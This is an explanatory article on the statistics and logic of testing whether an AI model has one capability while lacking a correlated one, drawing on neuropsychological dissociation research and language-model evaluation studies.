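# Testing whether an AI model has one capability while lacking a correlated one

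## What it means for a model to have one capability without another

A dissociation occurs when a person or AI model does much better at one kind of task than another, even though skill at one usually accompanies skill at the other. The idea comes from the study of brain injury. A patient who can no longer speak but still plays chess shows that a person can lose one ability and keep the other, even if healthy people usually have both. Researchers now make the same kind of claim about AI models, particularly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write software or solve mathematical problems.

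The claim that a model has one capability without another matters most when one of the two is dangerous. Suppose a developer sells a model that helps medical researchers understand viruses, and wants to assure a regulator that the model cannot help anyone make a virus more harmful. The two skills draw on much of the same knowledge. If models that have one usually have the other, the model's usefulness to researchers is a reason to doubt the assurance, and the developer needs evidence that this model is an exception.

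People also make the opposite mistake and credit a model with one capability because it has displayed another. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes a common case, in which readers take fluent text from a program as a sign of knowledge and reasoning because people who speak fluently usually have both. Testing is needed to find out whether that inference holds for programs.

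### Capability and measure

A capability is what a model can do across a stated range of tasks, such as adding any two numbers of up to ten digits. Evaluators cannot observe a capability directly, so they rely on a measure, which is a particular test together with a rule for scoring it. For example, a measure of addition might be 200 sums with one mark for each correct answer. The score is evidence of the capability, but it can overstate or understate it. A model trained on the same 200 sums may score well without being able to add. A model that can add may score zero because it writes its answers in a form that the marking program does not accept.

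People with aphasia show that a low test score doesn't always mean a lack of the tested ability. Global aphasia is a language impairment so severe that it leaves people with little more than a small set of words. Yet Mahowald and colleagues report that people with severe aphasia can still solve arithmetic problems, play chess and reason about cause and effect. Such a person would score near the bottom on an arithmetic test written as paragraphs of prose because they would struggle to understand the questions.

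### A patient whose memory should not have worked

In 1825, the French physician Bouillaud stated the principle that two activities are separate if injury can disrupt each without the other. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the idea from him to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who gave it its first clear working definition in 1955. Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* examined the kinds of dissociation and how each can mislead.

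Shallice had worked on one of the best-known cases himself, which the philosopher Davies retells in *Double Dissociation* (2010). In the 1960s the dominant theory held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so damage to the short-term store should also harm long-term memory. Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice studied a man known as KF, who had suffered a severe head injury. When asked to repeat two digits, KF could recall only the first, and he also did poorly with letters and words. But he performed normally on a standard test of learning paired items, which relies on long-term memory. Shallice told Warrington it was theoretically impossible when she first suggested to him that KF had lost one kind of memory and kept the other.

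Calling a person's performance "poor" or "normal" compares it with other people's. Recalling only one digit out of two is a poor result because healthy adults recall far more. Likewise, nobody can call an AI model's score of 20% on a test low without knowing what other models score.

### Reading one model's scores against others

In an invented example, an evaluator gives two measures, A and B, to 20 comparison models and wants to use their results to judge another model, M. The 20 models average 80% on A and 58% on B. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average, is 10 percentage points on A and 20 on B. M scores 81% on A and 20% on B.

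Percentages on two different tests are not on a common scale, since a ten-point shortfall is a full standard deviation on A and only half of one on B. The evaluator therefore converts each result to a standardized score:

standardized score = (model's score − average of the comparison models) ÷ standard deviation of the comparison models

M's standardized score is +0.1 on A, slightly above average, and −1.9 on B, almost two standard deviations below average, so the gap is 2.0. Neuropsychologists also standardize patients' scores before subtracting them, because most of the tests they want to compare use different scales, as Rittmo and McIntosh note in *The R package singcar*.

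The evaluator also needs the correlation between A and B, which measures how closely scores on the two rise and fall together across the comparison models. At +1, the evaluator can calculate a model's score on B exactly from its score on A. At 0, the score on A doesn't improve a linear prediction of B, and negative values mean that models high on A tend to be low on B. In the example the correlation is 0.8, so models that are strong on A are mostly strong on B, with exceptions. For comparison, Bates and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between naming objects and naming actions among 157 patients tested for language deficits, and 0.35 between understanding sentences and repeating them among 130 patients.

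How unusual a pair of scores is depends on the correlation between the two measures. Bates and colleagues imagine a state trooper who knows only that a wanted man is "very unusual" and must choose between two suspects by their positions on two scales. Fred is fairly close to average on both, while Charlie is extreme on both. If the scales are uncorrelated, the trooper should arrest Charlie. But if the correlation is 0.9, Charlie's two extreme scores would be expected to occur together, while Fred's two modest scores do not match and put him outside the region that contains 95% of the population. Similarly, M's result on A would be unremarkable by itself, but M might be unusual for having that result in combination with its result on B.

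Ordinary models show gaps too, because a correlation of 0.8 is not perfect. To judge whether a gap is unusually large, statisticians compute a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the model were an ordinary member of the population from which the comparison models come. By convention, a gap with a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, so about one ordinary model in twenty will be mistaken for an exception. The p-value is not the probability that M is ordinary, which also depends on how common real exceptions are.

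### The kinds of dissociation

Rittmo and McIntosh call an abnormally low score on one measure a deficit. A dissociation concerns the discrepancy between two measures. A single dissociation, which can be classical or strong, occurs when one individual does much better on measure A than on measure B, judged against a comparison group.

In a classical dissociation, the individual is abnormally low on one measure and within the normal range on the other, and the difference between the two is itself significant. KF's memory fits this pattern. Davies explains that the requirement about the difference is needed because, wherever one draws the line between normal and abnormal, a patient can fall just above it on one test and just below it on the other. If the line is at two standard deviations below the average, scores of −1.95 and −2.05 would count as one normal result and one deficit, though they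 hardly differ. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray proposed this requirement in *Wanted* (2003), and complained that researchers had thought carefully about what to infer from dissociations but much less about how to decide whether one is present.

In a strong dissociation, the individual is abnormally low on both measures but significantly lower on one of them. For example, a small model might be worse than its peers at both translation and arithmetic, but so much worse at arithmetic that its general weakness does not explain the difference. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, recommends relying on classical and strong dissociations because they minimize misleading patterns, including those that arise only because one task is more demanding than the other. Bates and colleagues use "strong dissociation" differently, to describe a person who is at least one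 standard deviation above the average on one measure and at least one below it on the other.

A double dissociation requires two individuals, one low on B only and the other low on A only. KF's counterpart is HM, who could not commit new events to long-term memory after surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes on both sides, but could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. Teuber asked for the second patient because a single dissociation may mean only that one ability is more vulnerable than the other to the same damage. That explanation is much harder to maintain if another patient shows the reverse pattern.

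For patients, these terms describe the loss of a capability. A model that scores low on B may never have acquired that capability. When applied to models, the definitions only compare M with the other models, regardless of why M's score is low.

### Three claims that sound alike

The sentence "M can do A but not B" can stand for any of three claims:

- a raw difference: M scores lower on B than on A;
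- a relative shortfall: M scores lower on B than its score on A predicts;
- an absence: M does not have the capability that B is meant to measure.

A raw difference in scores is very weak evidence that a model has capability A without capability B if the two tests differ in difficulty. Davies quotes an example from Shallice's 1988 book of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that separate parts of the mind read common and rare words, because rare words are harder to read. Any evaluator can produce a similar difference by choosing easy questions for A and hard ones for B.

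The invented example works the same way. The table shows M alongside the average comparison model and two other possible models, one stronger and one weaker.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Raw difference | Standardized A | Standardized B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 90% | 78% | 12 points | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Average comparison model | 80% | 58% | 22 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
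| Weaker model | 70% | 38% | 32 points | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| M | 81% | 20% | 61 points | +0.1 | −1.9 | 2.0 |

All four models score lower on B than on A. The weaker model is exactly as far below the average on B as on A, even though its score is 32 points lower on B. Only M's position relative to the average differs between the two tests. So finding that a model solves most of the coding tasks but few of the biology tasks is not evidence of a dissociation unless we know how other models do on the same tasks.

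A relative shortfall accounts for difficulty because the comparison models took the same tests. If the two measures are linearly related, the best prediction of a model's standardized score on B is its standardized score on A multiplied by the correlation. For M, that is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which corresponds to a raw score of about 60%. M scored 20%, which is 1.98 standard deviations below the prediction.

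That figure is almost the same as M's gap of 2.0, but only because M is so close to the average on A. The two numbers differ more for models far from the average. A model at +2.0 on A has a predicted score of +1.6 on B, since models that are outstanding on one measure tend to be somewhat less outstanding on another. If it scores exactly +1.6, it has a gap of 0.4 but no shortfall. A small gap in a very strong model may therefore be just what the correlation predicts.

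The tests for dissociations also look for a relative shortfall, which is much weaker than an absence. KF, for example, could still repeat one digit. M solved one in five of the tasks in B. If those are multiple-choice questions with five options, blind guessing would do as well, so M may have none of the capability. If each task is to write a working computer program, 20% means that M can already write some of them. The standardized score is −1.9 in both cases.

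A model can also lack a capability without showing any dissociation. Suppose test A covers school chemistry and test B is so hard that no existing model solves more than an occasional question. M may then lack the capability behind B entirely and still be a typical model.

The regulator in the opening example wants the developer to show that the model lacks the dangerous skill, or at least stays below some fixed level of it. A gap alone doesn't show either, because it measures only how the model compares with other models. If the 20 comparison models were all highly capable of making a virus more harmful, a model almost two standard deviations below them might still be capable enough to worry about. A gap can support the narrower claim that a low score on B reflects a specific weakness in a model that remains about as good as its peers on A. That would interest a developer who had tried to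 remove one skill from a model and keep the rest.

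## What can be inferred from a dissociation

M, the model in the invented example, scores about as well as its peers on A and almost two standard deviations below them on B. To conclude from this that a model can have one capability without the other, an evaluator has to accept four premises:

1. M's score on A shows that M has capability A.
2. M's score on B shows that M lacks capability B.
3. The gap between the scores is not due to chance.
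4. The gap is not due to B being the harder test.

If all four are true, at least one model has capability A without capability B, so A does not require B. M's scores are no evidence about whether a model could have B without A.

Premise 4 keeps the conclusion from being trivial. A model that can add but can't do calculus has one capability without the other, which is unsurprising. Premises 3 and 4 depend on the comparison models, which show how often ordinary models have gaps as large as M's and whether test difficulty could produce them. Premises 1 and 2 are about M, and accepting either one means treating a test score as proof of what M can or can't do.

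The four premises don't support the further conclusion, which people often draw, that M must use separate internal mechanisms for A and B. The developer who wants to reassure a regulator about viruses doesn't need that conclusion, because the model's internal organization doesn't matter to the regulator if the model can't do the dangerous thing. But a researcher who wants to remove one skill from a model without damaging the other does need to know about mechanisms.

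### Right answers without the capability

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof. Observers suspected the trainer of cheating, but Hans could answer when the trainer was away, and a 1904 study concluded that his abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw slight changes in the questioner's expression.

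Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* because AI models can also reach right answers in unintended ways. Even if a model's training data didn't include the test questions, it may have included questions similar enough for the model to piece together an answer.

One way to check whether a model is relying on memory is to change the questions so that memory no longer helps. Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" An earlier study had found that the language model GPT-3 could match or beat people on these puzzles. Mitchell and Lewis rewrote the puzzles with a reordered alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People solved the new versions about as well as the old ones, while GPT-3 and the later GPT models they tested did substantially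 worse.

Evaluators can also ask how a model reached its answer. Mitchell's group gave three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. When the models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of their other rules used features the puzzle designers had meant to be irrelevant, such as the numbers that stood for the colors. A stated rule is imperfect evidence of how a model solved a puzzle, though in this study the rules almost always matched the grids the models then produced. Since the models gave the intended rule for most of their correct answers, shortcuts account for only part of their success.

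If M's score on A comes from memorized answers, M may lack both capabilities. The gap would then show only that A's questions, but not B's, had leaked into its training data.

### Wrong answers despite the capability

Developmental psychologists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a particular task. Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers disagreed. The babies may know the toy is there but forget to look for it, or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

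Language models can fail for similar reasons. Mitchell cites Hu and Frank (2024), who studied several fairly small models. The probabilities these models assigned to sentences showed that they could distinguish grammatical ones from ungrammatical ones, but the models did poorly when asked to judge grammar directly. In Mitchell's own study, some models that received the grid puzzles as images stated the correct rule but got the answer wrong because they misjudged the size of the grid.

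A model may also refuse to answer. Suppose the developer has trained M to decline questions about making viruses more harmful, and the evaluator counts every refusal as a wrong answer. M will score close to zero even if it has all the relevant knowledge, and a user who finds a way around the refusals could still obtain it. A vague prompt can also lower the score if it leads M to give a different kind of answer from the one the evaluator wants.

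M may simply have had less training on tasks like those in B. This is hard for outsiders to check because developers often keep their training data secret, but researchers can give every model the same amount of training on such tasks and test them all again.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) used this approach in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* to find out why newer models score higher than older ones. They suspected that developers had begun to train models on the kinds of task that appear in popular tests, for example by adding question-and-answer material to the training data. This differs from training on the test questions themselves, and they don't regard it as cheating.

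One study compared 56 models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematical problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model, giving it a short extra round of training on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the newer models led by only half a point on each test, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many older models had scored no better than random guessing before fine-tuning and improved by ten points or more.

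The researchers also reproduced the original difference on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of older models, and the copies then scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the originals. This lead disappeared when they then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals.

Another of their experiments shows how much the format of a question can affect a model's score. On two further tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a model's answer is normally whichever of four options it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models did no better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. But when the researchers listed the four options and asked the models to pick one, the newer models did much better. An evaluator who used only the second format might have concluded that the older models lacked the knowledge, even though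 they had matched the newer models on the same questions in the first format.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 tests. The models came from six families and had at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The tests covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. The researchers first tested each model as it was. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each test, 1,464 in all, on that test's training questions, and scored each copy on questions not used in training.

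The study examined whether a model that ranks high on one test also ranks high on the others. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings. Without fine-tuning, tau averaged 0.52 across pairs of tests, so two tests agreed about which of two models was better roughly 76% of the time. With fine-tuning, the average was 0.76, or agreement about 88% of the time. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests.

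The change was largest for NQ-Open, a question-answering test on which some capable models had done very badly. Before fine-tuning, Qwen1.5-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, ranked about 50th of the 61 models, just behind a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters. After fine-tuning, Qwen1.5-14B ranked about 14th and the GPT-2 model about 57th. An evaluator who saw only the first ranking could easily have reported a dissociation in Qwen1.5-14B between NQ-Open and the tests on which it did well.

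Zhang and colleagues also arranged the scores in a matrix, with a row for each test and a column for each model, and asked how much of the variation a single dimension, called a general factor, could explain. If it explained everything, a model's score on any test would be the average for that test plus a fixed multiple of one number belonging to the model, so no model could be strong on A and weak on B. The researchers describe the matrix after fine-tuning as "essentially rank one", meaning that a single dimension explains nearly all the variation.

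| Result | Models as released | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between tests (tau) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement of NQ-Open with the other tests (tau) | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between the two mathematics tests (tau) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variation explained by the first dimension, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variation explained by the first dimension, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

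These results cast serious doubt on premise 2. Much of what looks like a missing capability in these models disappears once they have all had the same practice, so a low score on B is only weak evidence that a model lacks the capability until an evaluator has ruled out a lack of practice.

However, fine-tuning might create a capability that wasn't there before, especially since some of the models received as many as 50,000 training examples for a test. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their method compares the models' potential, not their performance as released. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, those that were better at predicting ordinary text before fine-tuning also tended to do better on the tests after it, with an average tau of 0.78. This suggests that the new rankings partly reflect earlier differences in general strength, but it doesn't show that any of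 the models already had the particular skill being tested.

"M lacks capability B" could mean that M can't do B now, or that M still couldn't do B after some training. The second claim matters to the regulator if the developer lets other people download and retrain M, but it is also much harder to support.

The study's results may not hold for other models and tests, because all 61 models are small by current standards and most of the tests are multiple choice. The researchers also left out six tests on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. That may have removed some of the cases in which practice fails to close a gap. Evaluators can't repeat the procedure on a commercial model if the company doesn't allow fine-tuning.

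The tests did not agree perfectly even with equal practice, so a real dissociation remains possible. A dissociation that persisted after the same fine-tuning would be more convincing, because lack of practice would be a less likely explanation and because large gaps are rarer when tests agree more closely.

### From separate capabilities to separate mechanisms

Even if all four premises are true and M has A without B, A and B may still depend on the same mechanism. Davies describes an example from the psychologist Karl Lashley, who trained rats to run mazes and then damaged their brains. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze. Rats could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore manage the simpler maze and fail the complex one. Lashley's explanation was that the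 complex maze needed more of the same cortex.

Shallice calls a pattern like this a resource artefact. The two tasks draw on one shared resource, and one of them requires more of it. In an AI model, the resource might be the number of parameters or the amount of training.

Teuber's reason for asking for a second patient with the opposite deficit also applies to AI models. If one model fails only at B and another fails only at A, a single shared resource can't easily explain both failures.

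But Shallice found that even opposite patterns can come from one resource. Suppose performance on A holds up well as the resource shrinks and then collapses, while performance on B declines steadily. Two invented models, P and Q, might then score as follows:

| Model | Amount of the resource | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Moderate | 95% | 70% |
| Q | Small | 20% | 40% |

Suppose P does better on test A than on test B, and Q does better on B than on A. If P still beats Q on both tests, Q may just have less of the same resource. To rule this out, Shallice requires a crossover, in which P beats Q on A and Q beats P on B. A single resource can't produce a crossover if having more of it never makes performance worse.

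A crossover can occur even when the two tasks don't rely on separate components. Davies describes a system with two components that both contribute to both tasks. If A depends more on one component and B on the other, partial damage to one or the other will produce opposite patterns. Shallice gave the example of two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. One can see at 9 degrees from the center but not at 15, and the other can see at 15 but not at 9. It would make little sense to conclude that people have separate visual systems for 9 and 15 degrees.

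### Damaged networks without modules

A module is a component that works fairly independently of the rest of a system. Starting in the 1990s, researchers tested whether modules can be inferred from double dissociations by building small neural networks, damaging them and checking what they could still do.

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) describes a network that mapped written words to their meanings. For every word, one set of connections produced a first approximation of the meaning and another set refined it. According to Davies, removing 20% of the first set severely damaged the network's reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the second set impaired concrete words more than abstract ones, because the richer meanings of concrete words had made the network rely more on the refining step. The network therefore showed a double dissociation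 between abstract and concrete words, although it had no module for either.

Unlike Plaut, who chose which connections to damage, Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, damaged them at random. They trained a network to form the plurals of nouns and the past tenses of verbs, then made 1,065 copies of it, each missing 3% of its connections. Most copies were moderately impaired, but some did well on regular verbs and badly on irregular nouns, and others did the opposite. Juola and Plunkett argue that these were the extremes of ordinary random variation. They add that neurologists tend to write up the rare patients with striking symptoms, so the published cases may be extremes too.

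In a later study, Plunkett and Bandelow (2006) damaged a similar network 13,720 times and counted how often one skill was impaired while the other stayed intact. They defined a skill as intact if the damaged network kept at least 95% of its original performance and impaired if it kept no more than half. By that standard, 126 networks had regular verbs intact and irregular verbs impaired, and one had the reverse. Davies estimates from this study that the probability of a double dissociation in a system with one mechanism is about 1.3 in a million.

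That estimate is for the chance that two damaged networks picked at random will show a double dissociation. Someone who searches all 13,720 networks for opposite patterns will find 126 pairs. The same problem arises when an evaluator searches hundreds of AI models for two with opposite weaknesses.

The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued in 1988 that a double dissociation doesn't in general justify inferring separate modules, as Bullinaria notes in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. One difficulty is that a test rarely draws on only one mental process. Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a "reversed association", in which two scores rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others.

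Van Orden, Pennington and Stone, in *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* (2001), complained that the method assumes the mind consists of modules. Researchers look for "pure" cases, patients whose damage affects only one module, but they have no fixed criteria for identifying them. When a case doesn't fit, they can always look for a purer one. An evaluator could make the same mistake with AI models by excluding every model whose weakness extends beyond B.

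### The defenders' replies

The cognitive neuropsychologist Max Coltheart regards a double dissociation as evidence for separate modules because modules are often the best explanation of it, even though other explanations are possible. He does not treat the inference as a logical proof. Shallice likewise warned in 1988 that people had begun to treat it almost as a matter of logic, and he listed several systems without modules that could produce double dissociations.

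Davies defends the same position, and argues that the critics have refuted a rule of logic on which researchers in the field never relied. He uses Bayes' theorem to make the position precise:

odds of separate mechanisms after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the double dissociation with separate mechanisms ÷ probability with one mechanism)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of separate mechanisms were 1 to 20, and that the double dissociation is ten times as likely if they exist as if they don't. The odds rise to 1 to 2, which is a large change, but a single mechanism is still more likely. Plunkett and Bandelow's result gives us only half of what we need to calculate the actual ratio. We also need to know how often random damage produces a double dissociation in a network that does have separate mechanisms, and Davies suggests running that experiment too.

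Some of the modeling evidence also favors the defenders. Shallice wrote in 1988 that nobody had yet obtained a strong double dissociation from a network that properly spread its processing across many units. The earliest networks that seemed to show one had so few units that single units acted as modules. Bullinaria and Chater later damaged networks without this problem and found dissociations in only one direction, with regular items surviving damage better than irregular ones.

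Bullinaria thinks Plaut's result differs from theirs mainly in terminology. Plaut's two sets of connections do different jobs, so one could reasonably call them modules, even though neither is specific to abstract or concrete words. But Bullinaria concedes that overall damage to a network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. An evaluator would therefore have to check that material similar to the questions in A and B appeared equally often in the model's training data.

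Davies sets out two assumptions about patients that the defenders' argument also relies on. The first is that all healthy people have the same basic mental organization, so KF and HM can both be evidence about the same system. The second is that brain damage can remove parts of that system but can't add new ones.

Neither assumption is safe for AI models. Two models from different developers may differ in design and training data, so one could use a single mechanism for A and B while the other uses two. Further training can also build new mechanisms, whereas the second assumption allows only for loss. Opposite patterns in two such models may show that a model can have either capability without the other, but they are poor evidence about how either model works inside. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by disabling different parts of two copies of the same model, since both copies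 start with the same organization.

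## How often a gap arises by chance when two measures are correlated

M scores +0.1 on A and −1.9 on B, a gap of 2.0. To rule out chance, an evaluator needs to know how often ordinary models have gaps that large. That frequency depends mainly on r, the correlation between A and B.

The calculation is simplest if the two scores follow a joint normal distribution (the two-dimensional version of the bell curve) and the evaluator knows their true averages, standard deviations and correlation across the population of models. With only 20 comparison models, the evaluator has to estimate these numbers, and the added uncertainty makes a large gap less surprising.

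### The spread of the gap

The variance of a set of scores is the square of their standard deviation. When we subtract one score from another, the variance of the result is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how far the scores vary together. Standardized scores have a variance of 1, and their covariance is simply r. Therefore:

variance of the gap = 1 + 1 − 2r

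standard deviation of the gap = √(2 − 2r)

The average gap is zero. Gaps tend to be smaller when the correlation is higher, because more of each model's strength or weakness appears in both scores and cancels out in the subtraction. If r were 1, every model's gap would be zero.

At r = 0.8, the standard deviation of the gap is √0.4, or 0.63. M's gap of 2.0 is 3.16 times that, which in a normal distribution gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0016, or about one ordinary model in 640. If A and B were uncorrelated, the standard deviation would be 1.41 and the p-value 0.16, so about one model in six would have a gap at least as large as M's.

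| Correlation (r) | Standard deviation of the gap | Gap that 5% of ordinary models exceed | Probability of a gap of 2.0 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| 0.35 | 1.14 | 2.23 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.046 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.24 | 0.0016 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.000008 |

These probabilities include gaps in both directions. If the evaluator, before seeing any scores, predicted that M would be weaker on B, only gaps in that direction count and the probability halves, to 0.0008 at r = 0.8.

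The p-value is very sensitive to r when r is high. If the true correlation is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the p-value for M rises from 0.0016 to 0.01. If it is 0.9, the p-value falls to about eight in a million.

### Why multiplying the two probabilities is wrong

Because A and B are correlated, the chance of the two scores occurring together can't be found by multiplying their separate probabilities. Half of all models score average or better on A, and 2.9% score as low as M on B, so multiplying would give 1.4%, or about one model in 70.

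Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the scores are independent. At r = 0.8, a model that does well on A is much less likely than other models to do very badly on B, and the correct probability is roughly one in 16,000. A gap of 2.0 is more common than this because it can also occur in models that score below average on A. Multiplying overestimates the probability of a result like M's by a factor of over 200.

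When the two results match, multiplying their probabilities errs in the opposite direction, making the match seem less likely than it is. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, studies developers who release a model only if it passes a set of automated tests. Suppose each test wrongly passes 30% of flawed models. If 20 such tests were independent, a flawed model would pass all of them about once in 29 billion attempts. If the continuous scores behind the pass marks have a correlation of just 0.3, it would pass all of them about once in 1,100 attempts, because a flaw missed by one test tends to be missed by the others. A regulator who multiplied the pass rates would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that a flawed model passes every test.

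### Passing one test and failing the other

Many evaluations report only whether a model passed. Suppose the pass mark on each test is the median, so half of all models pass A and half pass B. We can work out how many pass A and fail B by constructing the scores of an ordinary model from two independent random numbers, X and E, each with a normal distribution, an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

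score on A = X

score on B = rX + √(1 − r²) × E

The score on B then also has a standard deviation of 1, and its correlation with the score on A is r.

If we plot each model as a point, with X on the horizontal axis and E on the vertical axis, the points form a circular cloud because X and E are independent and have the same spread. Every direction from the center is equally likely. Models in the right half pass A. Models that fail B lie below a straight line through the center, which slopes down to the right at arcsin(r), the angle whose sine is r.

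The models that pass A and fail B therefore lie in a wedge at the lower right, between this line and the vertical axis. The wedge has an angle of 90° − arcsin(r). Dividing by the full circle gives the probability, which in radians is:

probability of passing A and failing B = 1/4 − arcsin(r) ÷ 2π

At r = 0, the wedge is a quarter of the circle, so the probability of passing A and failing B is 0.25, which equals one half times one half. At r = 0.8, the wedge is 36.9° wide and the probability is 0.10. In both cases, the probability of passing B and failing A is the same as that of passing A and failing B.

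One model in ten is enough to make dissociations of this kind very easy to find. Among 30 independent models at r = 0.8, the probability that at least one passes A and fails B is 1 − 0.898³⁰, or 0.96. A double dissociation also requires a model that passes B and fails A:

probability of a double dissociation = 1 − 2 × 0.898³⁰ + 0.795³⁰ = 0.92

The middle term subtracts the cases in which one of the two kinds of model is missing. The cases in which both are missing are subtracted twice, so the last term adds them back once.

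| Correlation (r) | Chance that one model passes A and fails B | Chance of at least one such model among 30 | Chance of a double dissociation among 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | over 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Even at a correlation of 0.95, an evaluator with 30 models is more likely than not to find a double dissociation by chance. Models from the same developer are not fully independent, so 30 real models may give fewer separate chances of finding one than the 30 independent models in the table.

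Many of these models barely pass A and barely fail B, so requiring a large gap removes nearly all of the dissociations. At r = 0.8, the probability that any of the 30 models has a gap of 2.0 or more is only about 5%. Crawford and Garthwaite (2005) simulated neuropsychological tests in *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies* and found that error rates among healthy people were high without a requirement about the gap and low with one.

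### One ability or two

The null hypothesis behind all these probabilities is that M is an ordinary member of the population. It doesn't specify why the scores of ordinary models have a correlation of 0.8. There are at least two possible reasons:

- A and B measure a single ability, and 20% of the variance in each score is independent measurement error.
- A and B measure two different abilities without any error, and the correlation between those abilities is 0.8.

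With normal distributions, both produce exactly the same pattern of scores, and therefore the same gaps and p-values. No analysis of one score per model on each test can distinguish them.

The two explanations differ in what would happen if the evaluator retested the models with new questions. Suppose an ordinary model has a gap of 1.0. If there is only one ability, the gap is measurement error and would average zero on later tests, but it would return if there are two abilities and the model really is better at one of them. A gap that isn't statistically significant can therefore reflect a real difference between two capabilities if differences of that size are common. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator needs to know each measure's reliability, which is the share of its variance that is not error.

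Positive correlations between all the questions on a test don't show that the test measures a single ability. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove that if a single ability determines an AI model's chance of answering each question correctly, models that get one question right should never be less likely to get another right. But they also show, using an approximation, that several abilities can produce the same pattern if they are positively correlated and having more of any of them never makes a correct answer less likely.

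### When the evaluator has only pass marks

If the evaluator knows only which models passed each test, and not their scores, they can record each pass as 1 and each fail as 0 and calculate the correlation between the two tests, which is called the phi coefficient. It is usually smaller than the correlation between the scores, because pass/fail results don't show how far each model was above or below the pass mark.

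When half the models pass each test, phi equals (2/π) × arcsin(r). At r = 0.8, phi is only 0.59. Pollanen gives this formula to warn against treating phi and r as interchangeable. If the evaluator used 0.59 in the calculation for M, the p-value would be 0.027 instead of 0.0016.

Unequal pass rates can make the problem much worse. Suppose 90% of models pass A, 20% pass B, and every model that passes B also passes A. This is the strongest positive relationship possible with those pass rates, yet phi is just 0.17. With those pass rates, at least 70% of models must pass A and fail B, however the two tests are related.

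*Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) shows that phi can reach 1 only if both events are equally common. Its example uses records from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients. Vaccination was clearly associated with survival, but phi was only 0.23, largely because deaths were much rarer than survivals.

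Tetrachoric correlation deals with unequal pass rates by assuming that each yes-or-no result depends on a hidden, normally distributed score. For the smallpox records it was 0.61. To calculate it for two AI tests, the evaluator counts the models that passed both tests, only A, only B, or neither. A computer then finds the correlation between the hidden scores that would produce those proportions.

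When half the models pass each test, we can find r by hand by reversing the wedge calculation. If 10.24% of models pass A and fail B, the wedge is 10.24% of the full circle, or 36.9°. The remaining 53.1° of the quarter circle is arcsin(r), so r is sin(53.1°), or 0.8.

The hidden scores may contain measurement error, in which case tetrachoric correlation understates the latent correlation (the correlation between the underlying abilities).

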